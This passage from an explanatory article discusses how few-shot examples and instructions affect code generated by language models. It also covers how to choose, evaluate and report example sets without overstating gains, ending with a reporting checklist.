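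The table gives average lengths in tokens. The effect size is the difference in first-answer length from the control prompt, divided by the standard deviation across runs. The last two columns are calculated from Bohr's averages.

| Prompt | First answer | Effect size | Tokens added in revision | Revised answer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,560 | | 266 | 2,826 | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 | −2.63 | 268 | 2,304 | 13% |
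| Instructions | 1,113 | −7.84 | 175 | 1,288 | 16% |
| Combined | 759 | −10.97 | 126 | 885 | 17% |

Examples shortened the first answer by 20%, instructions by 56% and the two together by 70%. The effect sizes are very large partly because every run used the same task, so programs written with the same prompt were similar in length. They don't show that the effect would be as large on other tasks.

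During revision, programs written with examples grew by as many tokens as the control programs, and those written with instructions grew by fewer. Bohr concludes that instructions kept the code concise during revision, while examples only affected the first answer. But the programs written with instructions were much shorter to begin with, and in percentage terms they grew the most and the control programs the least.

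The programs written with examples also stayed shorter after revision. They were still about 520 tokens shorter than the control programs, almost the same difference as before. All three style prompts kept most of their initial advantage. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that instructions shortened this program more than examples did, but weak evidence that the effect of instructions lasts longer.

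The model evidently copied the way the examples divided code into small functions, but not their lack of docstrings, the short descriptions at the start of a function. Programs written with examples averaged 4.4 functions per file, compared with 3.2 without guidance. Neither example function had a docstring, yet 99.5% of the functions and classes in programs written with examples had one, about the same as in the control programs. With instructions that explicitly discouraged docstrings, the figure was 38%.

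Although the instructions were to avoid unnecessary error checks, checks made up a larger share of the code than in the control programs. Bohr attributes this to the model keeping the essential checks while shortening the code around them.

The instructions had an advantage in this comparison because they asked directly for short code, and Bohr measured code length. The examples were two tiny functions, which can't show how long a complete program should be. Examples might do better for a convention such as returning all ties, because one example can show the whole pattern.

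The examples had a different advantage, because one of the two functions calculated the same statistics that the task required: the total number of events, the number of distinct users and the average value for each type of event. Some of the shortening may therefore have come from copying a compact solution rather than adopting a concise style. Examples from an unrelated program would have separated these two effects.

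Bohr acknowledges that the study covers one model, one task, one wording of each prompt and one round of revision. The study also used a lenient test with a five-row file, and nobody judged whether the shorter programs were easier to maintain.

### Matching a repository or a developer

Programmers usually want new code to look like the code around it, and this affects whether they use a model's suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that personal coding habits and a project's preferences help distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. It describes a filter based on this finding that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion before displaying it. The filter avoids some mismatches without changing how the model writes.

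A model's naming habits may conflict with a team's. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that in Python repositories created in September 2025, function names averaged 16.0 characters in those with signs of language-model use and 13.7 in the others. The difference may come from the models or from the kinds of projects that use them. If it comes from the models, a team that prefers short names will have to ask for them.

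Some teams set conventions with written rules. *cuRoboV2* (2026), which describes a robotics library, reports that its developers load files of rules on formatting, naming and documentation into every session with a language model to keep the style from drifting. This shows that teams use written rules in practice, but not that rules work better than examples.

A style rule is easiest to enforce when a program can check it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) lists 41 such constraints for code, including "Indent using exactly 2 spaces" and "Use single quotes for strings". A formatter could apply both without a model. It could also detect a variable name shorter than three characters, but a model is better suited to choosing the replacement, because that requires understanding what the variable is for.

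Examples can also be turned into rules. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a program that extracts preferences about communication and ways of working from a developer's past sessions with a coding agent. A later step refines these preferences into a short file for future sessions. The file can also include a few of the developer's own messages, but it is designed to avoid assumptions about programming languages, so it doesn't cover code style. The same approach could work for a repository's conventions. A developer could then read the rules and correct any that came from an old habit or a mistake, which is an advantage over giving the model raw examples.

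## Choosing and reporting examples without overstating capability

A paper on few-shot prompting usually prints a few of the model's outputs and reports the score for one set of examples. The researchers choose which outputs to print and which set to report, and either choice can make the examples seem more effective than they were, even if every output and score is accurate.

### What hand-picked outputs leave open

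In their caption, Rajkumar and colleagues describe the three before-and-after pairs from GeoQuery as "cherry-picked examples of Codex improvements". According to the heading of one pair, few-shot examples fixed Codex's argmax convention: Codex switched from sorting to a subquery when given them. Yet in the main text they speculate that Codex did well on GeoQuery without few-shot examples because it already shared the dataset's convention.

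These statements sound contradictory, but both could be true. Suppose 40 GeoQuery questions ask for a largest or smallest value. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Without examples | With ten examples | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subquery | Subquery | 35 | 6 |
| Sort | Subquery | 3 | 32 |
| Subquery | Sort | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | Sort | 1 | 1 |

In case A, Codex uses a subquery for 36 of the 40 questions when given no examples, so the speculation is right and the examples change little. In case B, it does so for only seven, so the speculation is wrong and the examples change most of the queries. Codex switches from sorting to a subquery on some questions in both cases, so the paper could have printed the same pair of queries in either.

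The other queries in the paper are inconclusive. Codex used a MIN subquery for Spider's question about the least populous country, but Rajkumar and colleagues printed that query to illustrate a disagreement with a reference that sorts, which a sorting query could not have done. They printed two more because those return an extra column, so the idiom didn't affect the choice. The one about the largest state uses a subquery, and the one about the busiest destination airport sorts.

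Only a count would show how often Codex used each idiom. A short program could fill in the table above by checking each query for a sort with `LIMIT 1` or a subquery with `MIN` or `MAX`.

### Drawing the changed outputs at random

Rajkumar and colleagues used a better method on Spider, where they judged 100 failed queries drawn at random. This let them estimate what share of all failed queries were acceptable. However, a sample of failures can reveal right answers that the benchmark marked wrong but not wrong answers that passed by luck, so it can only raise the estimate of a model's accuracy. A balanced check would also sample queries that passed.

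To find out what few-shot examples changed, a researcher should sample from all the questions on which the two prompts produced different code. On GeoQuery, the new aliases would make nearly every query count as different. Running both sets of queries through the same formatting program removes those differences. It also hides which prompt produced each query, which a labeller could otherwise tell from an alias like `STATEalias0`.

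The labeller then sees the question, the tables and the two queries in random order, and decides whether both queries are acceptable, only one is, or neither is. The researcher matches the queries to their prompts afterwards. If only the few-shot query is acceptable, the examples corrected an error, and if only the other query is, they introduced one. If both are acceptable but return different results, the examples changed a convention. A second labeller should judge the same queries independently, because people often disagree about what is acceptable.

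Suppose 40 of 50 sampled changes turn out to be changes of convention. The share in the sample is 80%, but the share among all the changes could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a range for it:

```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × sqrt(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the centre is 0.779 and the half-width is 0.109, so the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With eight out of ten it would run from 49% to 94%, and with 160 out of 200 from 74% to 85%. A sample of 50 is therefore enough to show that most of the changes are conventional, but not to estimate their share precisely. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for labelling mistakes, and no formula can give an interval for hand-picked outputs.

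The other ten changes matter too. Suppose the examples corrected an error in six of them and introduced an error in the other four, a net gain of two. A paper that printed only improvements could show readers all six corrections and none of the four new errors.

### Picking the best of many example sets

Choosing few-shot examples by their scores on the test questions can inflate the reported score. Suppose a team tries 20 sets of examples on those questions, and the sets average the same score as a prompt without examples, with a standard deviation of two points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best set will on average score 1.87 standard deviations, or about 3.7 points, above the mean. If the team reported only that set, it would credit the examples with this gain, even though they made no difference on average.

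The more sets a team tries, the larger this advantage becomes:

| Example sets tried | Average advantage of the best set, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Part of the advantage may be real, because some sets of examples are better than others. The rest comes from a lucky match between the examples and the test questions. If each accounts for half of the variance, the winning set should keep half of its 3.7-point lead on new questions, about 1.9 points. Choosing the set on separate questions and then scoring it once on the test removes only the part due to luck.

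Scores can realistically vary by about two points depending on which few-shot examples are used or how they are ordered. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on classification, multiple-choice and maths questions, using ten sets of examples for each task and ten orderings of each set. Changing the set gave an average standard deviation of 2.25 points, and changing only the order gave 1.97. Larger models tended to vary less, but GPT-5 Nano, the only commercial model in the study, was more sensitive to order than most of the others. The study included no programming tasks.

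The order of examples that worked best on one set of maths problems did about as well as a random order on another set.

The choice of random set can even determine whether examples help at all. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports five runs with each of five random sets of examples on requirements tracing, the task of linking a software project's requirements to related parts of the project. Some sets clearly beat the prompt without examples, and others did worse. A researcher who had tried only one set could have concluded either that examples help or that they hurt.

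### Counting the questions used to choose a prompt

If a team uses 200 solved questions to choose another ten as examples for its prompt, its result depends on all 210. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this tuned few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They distinguish it from true few-shot learning, in which the team makes every choice using only the few examples it has.

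"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested how well prompts can be chosen using only a few solved examples, on nine versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The main task was to complete statements of fact, such as where Dante was born, and each of the 41 types of fact came with up to 16 differently worded prompts. The researchers chose among these prompts by cross-validation on five solved examples. They hid one example, showed the model the other four, and measured how much probability it gave to the hidden answer. They repeated this for every example and every order, and kept the prompt that did best.

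The prompts that Perez and colleagues chose this way scored five to seven points below the best available prompt and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. A second selection method did no better, and neither did using up to 40 examples. For most of the models, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average one. The researchers concluded that earlier studies had greatly overestimated what models could do with only a few examples.

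The models are old and the prompts differed in wording rather than in their examples, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models writing code. But solved questions used to choose a prompt still count as examples. Li, Wang and colleagues could reliably find a good order for their examples, but only with about 250 extra solved questions. A company that has those questions can use them, as long as it doesn't report the result as what the model achieves with eight examples.

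Rajkumar and colleagues compared 11 prompts for Codex on Spider, and their headline score of 67.0% comes from the best one. They compared the prompts on the same questions they used for the reported score. The four prompts with table definitions and sample rows averaged 65.1%, so choosing the best of these four added about two points. Readers can allow for this gain because the paper lists every prompt.

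Rajkumar and colleagues compared Codex with T5-3B, a fine-tuned model whose learning rate they chose by its score on validation questions. This counts as tuned few-shot learning under Perez and colleagues' definition. The extra questions helped T5-3B, so they don't weaken the finding that Codex did better on GeoQuery.

Selecting few-shot examples is legitimate when the reported claim matches how they were chosen. The average score over random sets of examples estimates what someone would get from examples drawn the same way. The test score of a set chosen because it did best on separate questions shows what the model can do with well-chosen examples. Either score could be the right one to report, but a comparison between few-shot and zero-shot prompting should treat both equally. If a team tries 20 few-shot prompts, it should also try several zero-shot wordings.

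### Selection in studies of ordinary code

Li, Chen and colleagues compared five ways of searching for solutions to similar LeetCode problems to give models as examples. Qwen2.5-32B solved 55.2% of the problems in Python without examples and between 52.5% and 56.6% with them, depending on the search method. Reporting only the best method would suggest a gain of 1.4 points, but that gain was not statistically significant, and the average of the five methods was 0.6 points below the score without examples. In Java, all five methods scored lower than the model did without examples.

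In *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?* (2024), Xu, Xie and colleagues found a much larger gap between typical and best examples. Their examples were not solved programming tasks but tests of the function the model had to write, such as `factorize(1000) == [2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5]`. They added one test at a time to the prompt and measured the model's perplexity on the reference code. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better:

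| Model | No test | Average test | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.73 | 4.67 | 2.31 |
| Llama | 3.20 | 2.80 | 2.15 |
| CodeLlama | 3.21 | 3.35 | 1.76 |

On average, adding a test did not lower CodeLlama's perplexity, but adding the best one nearly halved it. Identifying the best test required the reference code, which a programmer who needs the function wouldn't have. The last column therefore shows how much a perfect choice could help, not how much improvement a user should expect.

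The paper also introduces two ways to select tests without the reference code for the new task. One picks the tests to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and the other uses a small trained network. These methods raised the share of tasks that CodeLlama solved by an average of 5.7% and 5.1%, respectively.

The most useful tests often specified something the request left unclear. A request to find a number's factors doesn't say whether to list repeated factors. The test with 1000 shows that it should, because its result lists 2 and 5 three times each. The least useful test, `factorize(83) == [83]`, is correct under either reading. Choosing the test with 1000 improves the prompt by completing the request, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at programming.

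The benefit of examples also depends on the model. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) put one to three solved tasks in the prompt. These examples clearly helped two earlier Codex models but made little difference to the strongest one, so a gain on one model is weak evidence that its successor will also improve.

Removing each example in turn and rerunning the test shows whether a gain depends on a single example. With ten examples, this takes ten extra runs. Qiu and colleagues define an example's usefulness as the increase in the model's error rate when that example is missing from the prompt. If the number is negative, the example does harm, even if it is correct. For the question to Codex about Iowa's neighbours, the obvious example to remove is the one about Missouri's. If Codex went back to inventing a table name without it, the improvement came from that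 near-copy rather than the other nine examples.

### How much of the variation comes from rigid scoring

Researchers have often found that trivial changes to a prompt can greatly affect scores. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes that preserved meaning shifted benchmark scores by tens of percentage points. Recent studies disagree about how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from the way benchmarks score their answers.

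*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts and scored them in two ways. One used standard rules, such as comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options or extracting an answer in a fixed format. The other used a second language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts under the standard rule. The standard deviation was 28 points under that rule and 0.5 points under the language-model judge. Average accuracy was also higher with the judge, because the standard rule had been rejecting correct answers.

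Strict scoring doesn't always cause this problem. On a set of maths problems, the standard scoring program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

Correctness still depended on the prompt for some questions. People checked the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was correct. These gains and losses largely cancel out in the average.

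*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity when the questions themselves were altered. The changes included typos, split or merged words, and extra characters around the prompt. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

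Each of those losses comes from the worst of several changes, so it overstates the typical loss, just as the best of 20 example sets overstates the typical gain. The typos were also severe, since by default each word had a 50% chance of being selected for one. Even a swap between two models with similar scores counts as a change in ranking.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions but left the questions unchanged. When Romanou and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the questions, Claude lost only 0.4 points, which fits the finding that rewording does little harm. But GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, so that finding doesn't hold for every model. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and expect it to do better with more.

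Hua and colleagues didn't test programming tasks, but their method would be easy to apply to SQL. A researcher could measure how much execution accuracy varies across example sets, then measure the variation again under a scoring rule that also accepts extra columns and either way of handling ties. If most of the variation disappears, the example sets differed mainly in the conventions they conveyed.

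### Scores that are too low

The same rigid scoring can make a model look less capable than it is. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) gives reasons for caution when reporting how language systems fail, and the same caution is needed when reporting zero-shot scores.

If examples raise a model's score only by showing it the benchmark's conventions, the score without examples was too low. Suppose examples raise a score from 60% to 70%, and a careful check finds that the whole gain came from leaving out columns that the reference doesn't include. The examples added no capability, because the model was already answering about 70% of the questions acceptably without them.

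Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company tests a model against its own analysts, who know from a style guide or from experience that the company reports all ties. If the model sees only the question, part of the difference in scores will come from the analysts knowing that rule. The company could instead give the model the guide or some solved examples, or recruit people who know SQL but have never seen the company's queries.

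A claim that a score is too low needs as much evidence as a claim that examples helped. Someone looking through a favourite model's failures can easily find a few that seem defensible. A random sample with blind labels also protects against this, especially if it includes answers from the competing model.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a few-shot gain should:

1. List every prompt and example set the team tried, with the rule for choosing the final one.
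2. Count all the solved questions that influenced the choice, including those that don't appear in the prompt.
3. Give the average and spread over several random example sets and orders, alongside several zero-shot wordings.
4. State whether the examples share databases, query templates or project code with the test tasks.
5. Give the number of answers that the examples corrected and the number they spoiled.
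6. Give the scores under the benchmark's own rule and under one that accepts other defensible answers, and list what the second rule accepts.
7. Print changed outputs from a random sample, with its size and how the labellers judged it, and mark any hand-picked ones.
8. Name the model version, its reasoning setting and the benchmark, and limit the claim to those conditions.
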